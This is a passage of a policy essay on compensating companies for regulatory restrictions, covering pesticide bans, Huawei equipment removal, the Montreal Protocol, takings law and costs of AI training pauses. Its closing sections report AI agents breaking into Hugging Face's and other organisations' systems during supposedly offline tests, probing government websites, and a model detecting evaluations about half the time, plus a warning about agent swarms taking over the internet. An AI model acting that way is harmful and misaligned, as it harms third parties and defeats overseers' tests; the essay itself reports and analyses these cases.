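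The most widely used products are therefore the most expensive to ban, although they may also do the most harm. One such product was dinoseb, a weedkiller that the EPA suspended in 1986 because it could cause birth defects. The agency acted despite its duty to pay, but that duty led to a dispute over payment. The EPA had agreed to process Cedar Chemical's claim for dinoseb stocks quickly, and in 1989 the two sides were in court over it, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Cedar Chem. Corp. v. United States* (1989).

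By then Congress had changed the rule. In *1988 FIFRA Amendments*, Ferguson and Gray (1989) describe how attempts to reform the pesticide law failed in 1982 and 1986, and how the 1988 law greatly sped up the EPA's review of pesticides approved under obsolete tests. A faster review was likely to lead to more bans, and under the old rule each ban could have required another compensation payment.

Farmers and others who had bought a banned pesticide to use could still claim compensation from the government. But OpenJurist's *7 USC 136m* shows that the money now came from the federal fund that pays court judgments, so a ban no longer competed with the agency's other work for funding. Dealers had to seek a refund from the company that had sold them the pesticide, unless it had warned them in writing that it would not give one. The pesticide law can therefore pass the loss up the supply chain as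 far as the manufacturer, whereas under the Tris ban it stopped at the garment makers.

The rule recently applied to DCPA, another weedkiller, which the EPA cancelled in October 2024. Its manufacturer, AMVAC, had already started collecting unused stocks and reimbursing distributors, shops and farmers. The EPA deducts these refunds from anything it owes to farmers, so AMVAC pays for much of the recall and the public compensates farmers whom AMVAC has not fully reimbursed.

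It is less clear that the old duty to pay had held the agency back. The EPA's emergency suspension of DCPA in August 2024 was its first in almost 40 years. If payment had been the main obstacle, the agency would probably have issued more emergency suspensions after 1988. Companies may have withdrawn dangerous products voluntarily instead, or the legal standard for an emergency may have been the barrier. The worry that a duty to pay deters regulators is reasonable in theory, but the pesticide record gives it only weak support.

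### Removing Huawei's equipment

The United States and Britain have told telecom companies to remove equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer. The two governments fear that China's government could use it to spy on networks or disrupt them, which Huawei denies. The United States offered to pay smaller companies for the work, while Britain offered no compensation.

The American programme covers the cost of removing, replacing and disposing of equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company. Only carriers with ten million customers or fewer can apply, according to CustomsMobile, which reproduces the regulations. Congress provided $1.9 billion, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved $4.98 billion in costs, so it could offer carriers only about 39.5 percent of that amount, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum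 Auction*.

A carrier that needs $10 million to replace its network and expects $3.95 million has to find the other $6.05 million itself. If it can't, it may not want to start, because it could run out of money with the network half replaced. By January 2024, only five participants had removed everything. According to TechYes, the head of the FCC wrote that almost 40 percent could not finish without more money and that several might have to shut down.

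In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion. The carriers with two million customers or fewer then got a promise of full reimbursement and a deadline of 8 May 2026. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) says that by mid-June these carriers had certified that they had removed all the equipment for 53 of their 126 applications, or 42 percent. Most of the others had extensions. About 35 percent of recent progress reports mentioned trouble getting replacement equipment, 15 percent labour shortages, 15 percent bad weather and 11 percent permits.

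The FCC had approved only $1.49 billion in claims by the end of May 2026, less than Congress initially provided, which suggests that engineers and equipment were in short supply as well as money. The funding shortage could still have caused delays because the money came with a limit for each carrier. One company could not use what another had not yet claimed, and carriers may have held back work they could not afford to complete. Paying earlier would probably have saved time, though perhaps not all the years the programme lost.

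In July 2020 the British government told mobile operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of that year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. It estimated that its restrictions on Huawei would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two or three years. Operators that disobey can be fined up to 10 percent of their turnover. BT, one of the largest operators, missed a separate deadline at the end of 2023 for removing Huawei equipment from its core network, which manages calls and data.

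| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to do the work | Mostly small carriers | Mostly large national operators |
| Payment | About 39.5 percent of approved costs at first, later 100 percent for most | None |
| Time allowed | One year from each carrier's first payment, with extensions | More than seven years for 5G equipment |
| Position in 2026 | 42 percent of the smaller carriers' applications complete in June | Final deadline still ahead |

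The two countries gave different orders to different kinds of companies, so comparing them can't show whether companies will do the work without payment if the government is firm enough. A national operator can borrow billions and replaces much of its equipment every few years anyway, so a deadline seven years away lets it combine the removal with planned upgrades. A rural carrier with a few thousand customers may have chosen Huawei because it was cheap. Measuring the effect of payment would require comparing similar carriers with different levels of funding. The American carriers before and after 2025 come closest, but by the later date they had also had more time to find equipment and workers.

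Britain's long deadline also helped the operators. Trebilcock lists postponement as an alternative to compensation, and it saved them money but left the suspect equipment in place for longer. That may be acceptable for a threat that builds slowly, but it would not have worked for a sweetener or for pyjamas that governments thought might be giving children cancer.

### Paying for the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, foam and aerosol cans, while scientists were still working out how badly they damaged the ozone layer. India and China did not join at first. They had done little to cause the problem, and they did not want to pay for more expensive technology. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay for poorer ones to comply, and India and China joined within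 two years. Payment seems to have been necessary to get them to adopt the restriction.

The fund pays *agreed incremental costs*, meaning the extra cost of doing without the banned chemical, minus any savings. A committee with equal numbers of members from rich and developing countries decides what counts. As an invented example, suppose a refrigerator factory needs new machinery for 800,000, trials and training for 100,000, and a replacement chemical that costs an extra 150,000 at first. The new process saves 50,000 in electricity, so the incremental cost is 1 million. If the owner also spends 600,000 on expanding the factory, the fund does not cover that. If a company from a rich country owns 30 percent of the factory, the fund pays only 700,000.

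The fund also won't pay to convert factories built after July 1995, so nobody can open a CFC factory to be paid for closing it. It pays many of its larger grants in instalments, and a country must show that it has met its targets before it gets the next one. These rules address two problems with the Danish mink scheme and the Tris bill, because payments are based on a measured cost and the recipient has to comply first.

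Companies in rich countries got nothing from the fund, and the United States taxed CFCs. Yet DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, supported international limits in 1986, before the treaty existed. It was working on substitutes, which it could sell at a higher price if the limits also applied to its competitors. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that didn't join, so a company could not easily avoid the limits by moving production to one of them.

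Russia had neither the money nor the substitutes to phase out CFCs. The treaty classed it as a developed country, so it could not use the fund, and in 1995 it announced that it would miss the 1996 deadline. Other donors then helped pay for the change, and Russia closed its CFC factories at the end of 2000. Developing countries, with the fund's help, ended nearly all their CFC use by 2010.

Payment did not prevent all cheating. In 1999 the fund agreed to give China $150 million to close its CFC production. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Some foam makers had apparently gone back to CFC-11 because it was cheaper. The government had taken the money, but the workshops decided for themselves whether the savings were worth the risk of getting caught.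 Emissions fell after scientists published their measurements and Chinese officials stepped up inspections.

### Which companies need the money

As with the carmakers and the quarantined egg farm, whether a company can pass on the cost depends largely on whether its competitors face it too. Suppose a restriction adds 10 to the cost of serving each customer. If every company has this extra cost, the price might rise by 8 and each company would lose 2 per customer. If only one company has it, that company would lose nearly the full 10, and a government that wanted to cover the loss would have to pay it nearly five times as much per customer. Most of Britain's large mobile operators had used Huawei equipment, whereas America's rural carriers compete with national companies that had bought very little of it.

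Governments can therefore sometimes make compensation unnecessary by extending the restriction to competitors. This is easier when a company sells only in one country, because a national rule does not bind its foreign rivals. Covering nearly everyone under the Montreal Protocol took a treaty, a fund and trade restrictions.

A good substitute reduces the loss further and may turn it into a gain. Coca-Cola lost its stock of diet drinks but kept its customers because it had a new recipe ready, while the growers' cooperative had no second harvest to sell instead. Substitutes take time to develop, so a company warned for years has less excuse for lacking one than a company that learns of the danger on the day of the ban.

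The purpose of paying a company depends partly on its size. The small garment makers needed cash quickly to survive, and a loan in 1977 might have helped them more than a right to sue in 1982. Springs Mills could afford to comply with the ban, but it could also afford to get the ban overturned in court, so a government might pay such a company not to sue. Large companies usually have larger losses, so if the government pays every company the same percentage of its losses, most of the money will go to companies that could have managed without it.

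## What the law makes governments pay for, and limits on AI

Springs Mills defeated the Tris ban on procedural grounds. A company can also accept that the government may restrict it but argue that the constitution entitles it to compensation. In the United States, this argument rests on the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use.

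Most restrictions cost somebody money, and American judges have never required payment for all of them. Their usual starting point is *Armstrong v. United States* (1960). Suppliers to a shipyard building boats for the navy held liens, which let them claim against the unfinished boats if the yard didn't pay. The yard defaulted and the government took the hulls, making the liens worthless. The Supreme Court ruled for the suppliers, because the Takings Clause stops the government from making a few people carry burdens that "in all fairness and justice, should be borne by the public as a whole". Michelman would have agreed, but the principle doesn't specify which burdens those are.

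### Cedars, beaches and a moratorium

The Supreme Court's best-known case on disease control is *Miller v. Schoene* (1928). Virginia had ordered some landowners to fell their red cedars because of cedar rust, a fungus that does little harm to cedars but ruins nearby apple trees. The owners kept the timber and got $100 towards the cost of felling, but nothing for the loss of the living trees. The court unanimously upheld the order, reasoning that one kind of tree would be harmed whatever the state did, so the state could save the kind that was worth more to the public. On this precedent, an American poultry keeper has a weak constitutional claim for a culled flock, and her indemnity comes from a law that Congress could repeal.

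Modern courts usually apply a test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978), where the city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it. Judges weigh how much value the owner lost, how far the rule upset the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the "character" of the government's action. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, says the meaning of "character" is often mysterious. Owners seldom win under this test. In *Penn Central*, the city won, partly because the owner could still run the station at a profit.

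Owners are more likely to be compensated when a rule leaves their land with no economic use. David Lucas, a developer, paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, and two years later the state banned building on them. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a rule that removes all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, unless the state's existing property or nuisance law already prohibited that use. For example, the owner of a nuclear plant found to sit on an earthquake fault would get nothing if ordered to remove it, because nobody ever had the right to run a reactor there. South Carolina's courts found no existing law that prohibited building houses on Lucas's lots. The state had to buy the lots and then sold them to a builder, which suggests that it cared less about the ban once it had to pay for it.

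The nuisance exception works a little like a contract whose payment depends on the outcome. An owner gets no compensation if the activity proves dangerous but may have a claim if it proves harmless. Nobody can say, though, how much evidence a court would require while the danger is still uncertain.

*Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) is the most important precedent for temporary pauses. An agency stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan to protect the water. The landowners argued that the total-loss rule applied because they had lost every use of their land during that time. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, reasoning that land recovers its value when a ban ends, so judges must look beyond the period of the ban. A temporary ban is therefore a taking only if the owner wins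 under the Penn Central test. The majority also thought that moratoria longer than a year might deserve special scepticism.

This decision would help a government that paused AI training, though the comparison with land is poor. A building plot is as useful after 32 months as before, whereas an AI model could be obsolete by then and the chips that trained it would have lost much of their value. An AI developer could reasonably argue that a long enough pause destroys the property instead of delaying its use.

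### Restaurants and landlords in the pandemic

Pennsylvania's governor closed most "non-life-sustaining" businesses in March 2020. Owners sued in *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf* (2020) and lost in the state's supreme court, which followed *Tahoe-Sierra* and reasoned that the closure was only temporary. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Landlords have had more success. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, barred landlords from evicting many tenants who couldn't pay their rent. The Supreme Court ended the ban in August 2021 because the agency probably had no power to impose it. In *Darby Development Co. v. United States* (2024), a federal appeals court voted two to one to let landlords' claim for compensation go ahead. The majority thought that making landlords house people they had a right to remove was a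 physical intrusion similar to the one in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), which required payment when California let union organisers onto private farms. The majority also held that the government could owe compensation even though the CDC had exceeded its powers.

The Darby ruling did not award the landlords any money. Other appeals courts have disagreed about such claims, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear a similar case from Los Angeles, although two justices wanted to settle the question.

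American law protects owners best against occupation and seizure, so the difference between these cases has little to do with who suffered more. A landlord who had to keep tenants and lost two months' rent may have a stronger claim than a restaurant owner who had to turn away customers and lost her life savings. Legislatures have to deal with most other hardship.

### Fish, cream and nuclear plants

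European courts have also allowed governments to control disease without compensating owners. In the 1990s the British authorities ordered two companies, Booker Aquaculture and Hydro Seafood, to destroy fish at infected farms in Scotland, and paid them nothing. In *Booker Aquaculture* (2003), the European Court of Justice found that this did not violate their right to property, because the companies still had their farms and could restock them, sick fish had no market value, and disease was a normal risk of the business. EU law allowed member states to pay compensation but did not require it.

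German and French law give more weight to how unequally a loss is distributed. German courts recognise a claim for *special sacrifice* when the state makes someone give up more for the public than it asks of others. The French principle of *equality before public burdens* can lead to a similar result. In *La Fleurette* (1938), a company had to stop making its imitation cream because a law banned such products to protect dairy farmers. France's highest administrative court ordered the state to compensate the company, because almost nobody else had suffered from the law and parliament had not ruled out compensation. The court also noted that nobody claimed the product was dangerous. A pause that affected only a few frontier developers would be just as unequal, but the government would certainly claim that their product was dangerous.

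Germany's nuclear phase-out is the closest European parallel to an AI pause. In 2002 the country limited how much more electricity each reactor could produce, and in late 2010 parliament extended the reactors' lives by an average of twelve years. Nothing had gone wrong at a German plant, but after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, the government immediately halted the country's oldest reactors for three months. Parliament then set closing dates for every reactor, the last in 2022.

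The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that parliament could do this, even if only the public's willingness to accept the risk had changed. The closure was not an expropriation, because the state had not acquired the plants. But the court required a remedy for companies that could no longer produce all the electricity the 2002 law had promised them, and for companies that had spent money on their plants between the extension and the accident, relying on the extension. It did not protect the profits companies had expected from the additional twelve years.

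The court found Parliament's first compensation law inadequate and ordered a new one in 2020. In March 2021, ten years after Fukushima, the government agreed to pay about €2.43 billion, of which Vattenfall got €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million. Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned company, also dropped an international arbitration claim for more than €4 billion. A payment agreed so late could hardly have influenced decisions to switch off reactors in 2011.

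E.ON also sued for about €380 million over the first three months. A court in Hanover rejected the claim in 2016 because E.ON hadn't challenged the order while it was in force. The ruling gives companies a reason to sue as soon as they receive a precautionary order, when a government most wants them to cooperate.

### AI companies' secrets

The first takings dispute over AI concerns what companies must reveal. A *trade secret* is information that its owner has tried to keep from competitors and that is valuable because they don't have it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. Pesticide makers had to give the EPA their test data, and for some years the law guaranteed that the data would be kept secret. The EPA could not use data submitted in those years to approve competitors' products without compensating the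 companies that had submitted it.

Musser, a law student and former AI policy analyst, expects more such disputes because AI companies depend heavily on secrecy. Copyright probably does not cover a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because no human wrote them. Patents cover only some inventions, and much progress comes from better data and accumulated know-how that nobody can patent. Publication permanently ends a trade secret and could help outsiders plant harmful material in a model's future training data.

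According to Musser, only one court has struck down an entire law for taking trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court ruled against a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to reveal what was in their products. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought that publishing a secret was a total loss, as in *Lucas*. The other would have applied the *Lucas* rule only to land, but thought the companies won under *Penn Central*.

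California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, including its sources, size and processing. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) compared xAI's position to that of the suppliers in Armstrong, who had property before the government acted and none afterwards. It also argued that xAI would win under Penn Central. The company had begun investing in early 2023, nearly a year before a legislator introduced the bill, and it said competitors would gain far more from the information than consumers would. California offered no way to claim compensation.

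Julius Hattingh of the Institute for Law & AI was unconvinced. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (2026), he points out that a company with a secret method for filtering data can say that it filters its data without revealing the method. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. He also thought that a company entering such a new industry should have expected regulation. California could argue that disclosure is a condition of selling there, though that argument works badly for models released before the law existed, since their makers can no longer choose to stay out.

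Hattingh calls AB 2013 a precautionary regulation because researchers may discover only later which details of the data matter. CAIDP, which supports the law, gives a more specific reason in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. It says that leaving certain material out of the training data is probably the best safeguard against AI helping with biological or chemical weapons, and that outsiders can't check whether this was done without information about the data. This supports disclosure to a regulator more than disclosure to the public, and Hattingh accepts that confidential disclosure might meet some of the need.

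On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to block California's AI training data law. xAI had explained in general terms why datasets might be valuable, but had not said that its own were unusual, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). This is awkward for a company, which must describe a secret precisely enough to show that it exists. The judge left open the possibility that xAI could succeed with better evidence.

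xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judges appeared sceptical at the hearing on 18 November 2026, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. One of them did ask the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the duty to disclose remained in force, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The appeal concerns only a temporary block, so even a ruling for xAI would not finally settle whether California owes it anything.

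A dispute over Oregon's drug-pricing law may matter more. The law requires drug companies to report pricing information and lets officials publish trade secrets when the public interest demands it. A trial judge ruled that publishing trade secrets on this ground was a taking. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), finding that none of the Penn Central factors favored the industry. According to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*, the drug companies have asked the Supreme Court to decide whether businesses in "highly regulated" industries can never reasonably expect to keep their secrets. *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions* (Scherer, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the justices asked the federal government for its views. If the Court rules that such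 businesses never can, each new AI rule would weaken developers' claims against the next one by making their industry more highly regulated.

### A claims procedure

Musser's most useful advice to legislators is to give companies a way to claim compensation. Massachusetts lost its whole tobacco law because it had not provided one. The pesticide law in Monsanto sent disputes over the value of the data to arbitration, and the Supreme Court accepted that. With such a procedure, a company that objects to a rule can argue about money but will find it much harder to block the rule, so compensation is needed here to make the restriction last.

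Legislators can also reduce what the government might owe. Musser suggests that they refuse to promise secrecy for information that companies submit to get a licence, though some scholars think the government can't make companies give up property in exchange for permission. He also recommends performance standards, since a company can prove that its model passes a test without revealing how it built the model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require frontier developers to explain how they limit catastrophic risks, exempt trade secrets. This makes a takings claim unlikely, but a developer might label an embarrassing finding a trade secret.

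Takings claims threaten federal rules less than state rules. A company can usually sue the federal government for money in the Court of Federal Claims, so judges have little reason to block a federal restriction as an unpaid taking. The restriction would stay in force while the parties argued over compensation.

### Pauses, halts and seizures

Disclosure is only one way to restrict an AI company. The precedents suggest roughly how strong a takings claim would be in other cases:

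| Restriction | Strength of the claim | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a specific trade secret | Fairly strong | The company should have expected disclosure |
| Confidential report to a regulator | Weak | The secret survives |
| Temporary ban on a training run | Weak | The company keeps its chips, data and older models |
| Halt to deployment | Weak, but stronger if permanent | Sellers of goods should expect new rules |
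| Seizure of chips | Strong | A genuine emergency |
| Seizure of company stock | Strong | A court accepts that it is a tax |

A claim over a training ban would depend heavily on what the judge counted as the property. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer owns chips worth $3 billion with a working life of five years, and has spent $200 million on a half-finished model. A regulator stops the run for nine months, by which time the model is obsolete. During the ban the chips can run the company's older models, which recovers 70 percent of their usual value. The company loses $135 million on the chips and $200 million on the model. The combined loss is about 10 percent of its $3.2 billion investment, but a judge who counted only the half-finished model as the property would find a total loss. The Supreme Court has generally looked at an owner's property as a whole, so a judge would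 more likely use the 10 percent figure, and the company would probably lose under Penn Central. It would have a better case if the government had licensed the run and then reversed the decision, like the German companies that invested after the 2010 extension.

A halt to deployment would stop a developer from selling a model it has already built. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling Native American artefacts that contained eagle feathers, even though the traders had acquired them lawfully. The traders could still keep the artefacts or charge people to see them, and the court considered lost profits alone a weak basis for a claim. A developer that could still use its model internally would be in a similar position. If the halt also banned internal use forever, the developer could argue that its loss was total. But the majority in *Lucas* suggested that owners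 of goods, unlike landowners, should expect that a new rule might make their property worthless.

Deployers would have even less chance of compensation. During the First World War, a company called Omnia had a contract to buy steel cheaply, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government had taken the steel and not the contract, so it owed Omnia nothing. A firm that built its customer service around a model would probably get nothing either if a regulator switched the model off.

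These claims are untested because no American court has had to decide whether a government must pay when it bans a training run or halts a model. Companies may also prefer other arguments. When Minnesota banned AI tools that make fake nude images of people, xAI sued on free-speech grounds and did not allege a taking, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. A judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue. The company appealed.

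*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) studies the legal risks of licensing the training and release of AI models. Mark and Scher concentrate on free speech, administrative law and due process, and do not include takings among the main risks. They expect courts to accept a well-designed licensing system but to be much more suspicious of secrecy rules for AI research. A rule that violates free speech would still be unlawful if the government paid compensation.

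The law treats seizing property differently from restricting its use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the federal government had ordered raisin growers to hand over part of their crop to keep prices up. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a taking, and that the government must pay for movable goods it takes, just as it must for land. The same rule would apply if the government seized a company's chips, whether or not the company could win compensation for a pause that left them idle. The main exception is for emergencies. The US Army destroyed oil terminals in Manila in 1941 so that the advancing Japanese couldn't use them, and the Supreme Court later held that the owners had no constitutional right to payment. A court might apply that reasoning to an AI system that was already causing a disaster, but it would be hard to apply to chips seized because of what somebody might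 do with them in three years.

Senator Bernie Sanders has instead proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, paid in shares, and the government would use its votes to block harmful decisions, according to Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, the law professor Ilya Somin calls this an obvious taking. He argues that taking half a company would still require payment, since the Supreme Court has required it even when a landlord had to give up a little roof space for a cable box. He also argues that if the government could avoid paying by calling a seizure a tax, it could seize anyone's house.

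Somin admits that the boundary between a tax and a taking can be unclear, and a court could see the plan differently if a general rule applied it to all large companies. But he is probably right that singling out a few companies in order to control them would be a taking. The government would then have to pay market value for the shares. It would gain the votes that Sanders wants, but the purchase itself would not make the public richer.

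## What restraint costs AI developers, and whether money is the obstacle

American courts would probably not make the government compensate a frontier developer for a temporary ban on training. Yet in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training at their own expense. Those pauses lasted weeks or months, but some people want governments to impose pauses lasting years. Whether a company would need compensation for a pause that long depends on what it would lose and how much of the loss a payment could cover.

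### Idle chips and late models

Developers have to book computing capacity years before they know how much they will use. In October 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it disclosed that it had promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. It must pay most of this whether or not it uses the capacity, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). It also agreed to pay SpaceXAI, a SpaceX subsidiary, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reported. At that rate, Anthropic would waste about $4.3 billion if it left the SpaceXAI capacity idle for six weeks.

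A training pause doesn't have to leave chips idle, because developers can use them to run existing models for customers or do safety research. The Indian Express article *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic used 6 percent of its AI research computing for safety in a sample week in July, which left plenty of room for more. A halt to deployment would waste much more capacity than a halt to training.

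Delaying a model probably costs a developer more than leaving chips idle. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Most of its revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use, and many of them can cut their spending at any time. Its revenue grew by 45 percent that quarter, to $16.8 billion. If new models accounted for all of this growth, a six-week delay would reduce revenue by about 16 percent, or $2.6 billion a quarter at the third-quarter level. This estimate is probably too high if rivals delay their models too, since customers would then have nothing better to switch to.

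Anthropic could afford a delay of that length. It held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the AI blogger thezvi, and its share sale in November raised another $81 billion. Unlike the waiter in quarantine, who might be unable to comply without help, a company with that much money can choose whether to comply.

A long pause could change this, because Anthropic signed its computing contracts expecting to keep growing. Yeni Şafak puts Anthropic's firm commitments since late 2025 at $417 billion or more, nearly 13 years of revenue at its rate in the first half of 2026. If a pause of several years stopped revenue growth, even a very rich developer might be unable to pay its suppliers. The government could then end up deciding whether to rescue the company or release it from its contracts.

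### Ground lost to rivals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American AI developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. A six-week delay would use up 12 to 23 percent of a six-to-twelve-month lead if Chinese developers kept working. Anthropic told investors that its safety measures could slow it relative to competitors that did not adopt them.

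A lost lead may also be hard to win back, because developers increasingly use their models to build the next ones, and a better model is more help. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought AI was responsible for much of the increase, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported.

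Compensation could cover the chips and the lost sales fairly easily, but a lead over rivals is much harder to value. Anthropic planned to list its shares at a valuation of about $1 trillion, and most of that must come from the profits investors expect in the future. If a pause let a rival take over the market permanently, full compensation could run to hundreds of billions of dollars. Nobody could say how much of the loss the pause had caused, because the company might have lost its lead anyway. Yeni Şafak notes that none of the leading companies has stayed ahead for long.

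Developers also worry about losing staff and investors. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, argues that every week a company holds back gives rivals a chance to release a better model and draw away the company's customers, investors and best researchers. But caution can also help a company recruit. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asks new recruits to tell this to the companies they turned down. Companies can also lose staff by pressing ahead. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits his departure with bringing safety concerns to a wide audience.

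Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's longest announced delay. On 30 November 2026, Amodei said the company would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares rose 15.9 percent that day. This is weak evidence, because other news may have moved the price. The announcement also came with a call for rules that would slow Anthropic's competitors, and shareholders might react very differently to a delay that nobody else had to match.

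### Pauses that nobody paid for

OpenAI's pauses followed trouble with its own models. In July its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then stopped some of the training for its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and held back its largest planned training run until late August. In September it stopped training its latest models again after agents probed American government websites, the Associated Press reported. On 28 September it halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*.

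During cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access, four of Anthropic's models got into other organisations' computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported that the company suspended some of these tests and paused some of its riskier *reinforcement learning environments*, in which models learn by attempting tasks and getting scores. Anthropic also delayed *pretraining*, the initial stage of training, for a new model by more than a month to better protect the model against theft.

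These companies gave up money and time without any promise of compensation, so payment is not necessary for every pause. But most of these pauses also protected the companies themselves. A developer that loses control of its agents faces lawsuits and investigations, and one whose model weights are stolen loses valuable property. In the compliance condition, L, the company's own loss that a pause could avert, was large for both companies. After the break-ins, they also had good reason to think the danger was real. A company required to stop because of a danger that it doubts, and that mainly threatens other people, has much less reason to comply without compensation.

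The companies also decided for themselves what to stop and when to start again. OpenAI paused its biggest training run while it tightened its security and ran more tests on GPT-6 Astra. The testers found that the model detected about half the time that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to trust. They told OpenAI that they could not determine whether it was safe, according to Rodriguez, and the company released it anyway. A regulator might have kept the model off the market for another six months, which would have cost OpenAI much more.

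Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of willingness to take precautions without payment. Amodei said the delay did not follow any specific incident, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January. But the company chose a delay it could afford, and Amodei was trying to persuade Congress and other companies to slow down, so he had something to gain from setting an example. A voluntary six-week delay is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if a regulator ordered it to stop for two years.

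The companies' written policies show more clearly that they fear falling behind competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. It had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but under the new version it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI added a similar exception in 2025, which lets it relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

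Both exceptions depend on what rivals do, which suggests that lost revenue is not developers' only concern. If it were, it would not matter much whether a competitor was six months behind or one month behind. But a developer might cite rivals because they are a more respectable excuse than profit, and the two are hard to separate, since a company that falls behind also loses money.

### What Amodei asks for

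Amodei's two essays are the fullest statement of what a leading developer wants in return for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said he made his September proposal because AI had started to speed up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He thought a more capable swarm might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He also thought an extra year or two of safety work before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

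Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so they could check whether it was keeping its promises. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would try to reach an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did, but it did not make the same commitment on pace. After reading the company's prospectus in October, thezvi concluded that it would not slow down alone. The company announced a delay a month later, which was a modest exception to that conclusion.

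Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models and audit the developers.
3. Embedded evaluators would become a legal requirement.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI from taking over its own development completely.
5. Regulators would block models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

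Amodei suggested that the speed limit might require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

Neither the three steps nor the five principles include a payment to developers. In passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei also says that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from liability, and that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter rules than Congress.

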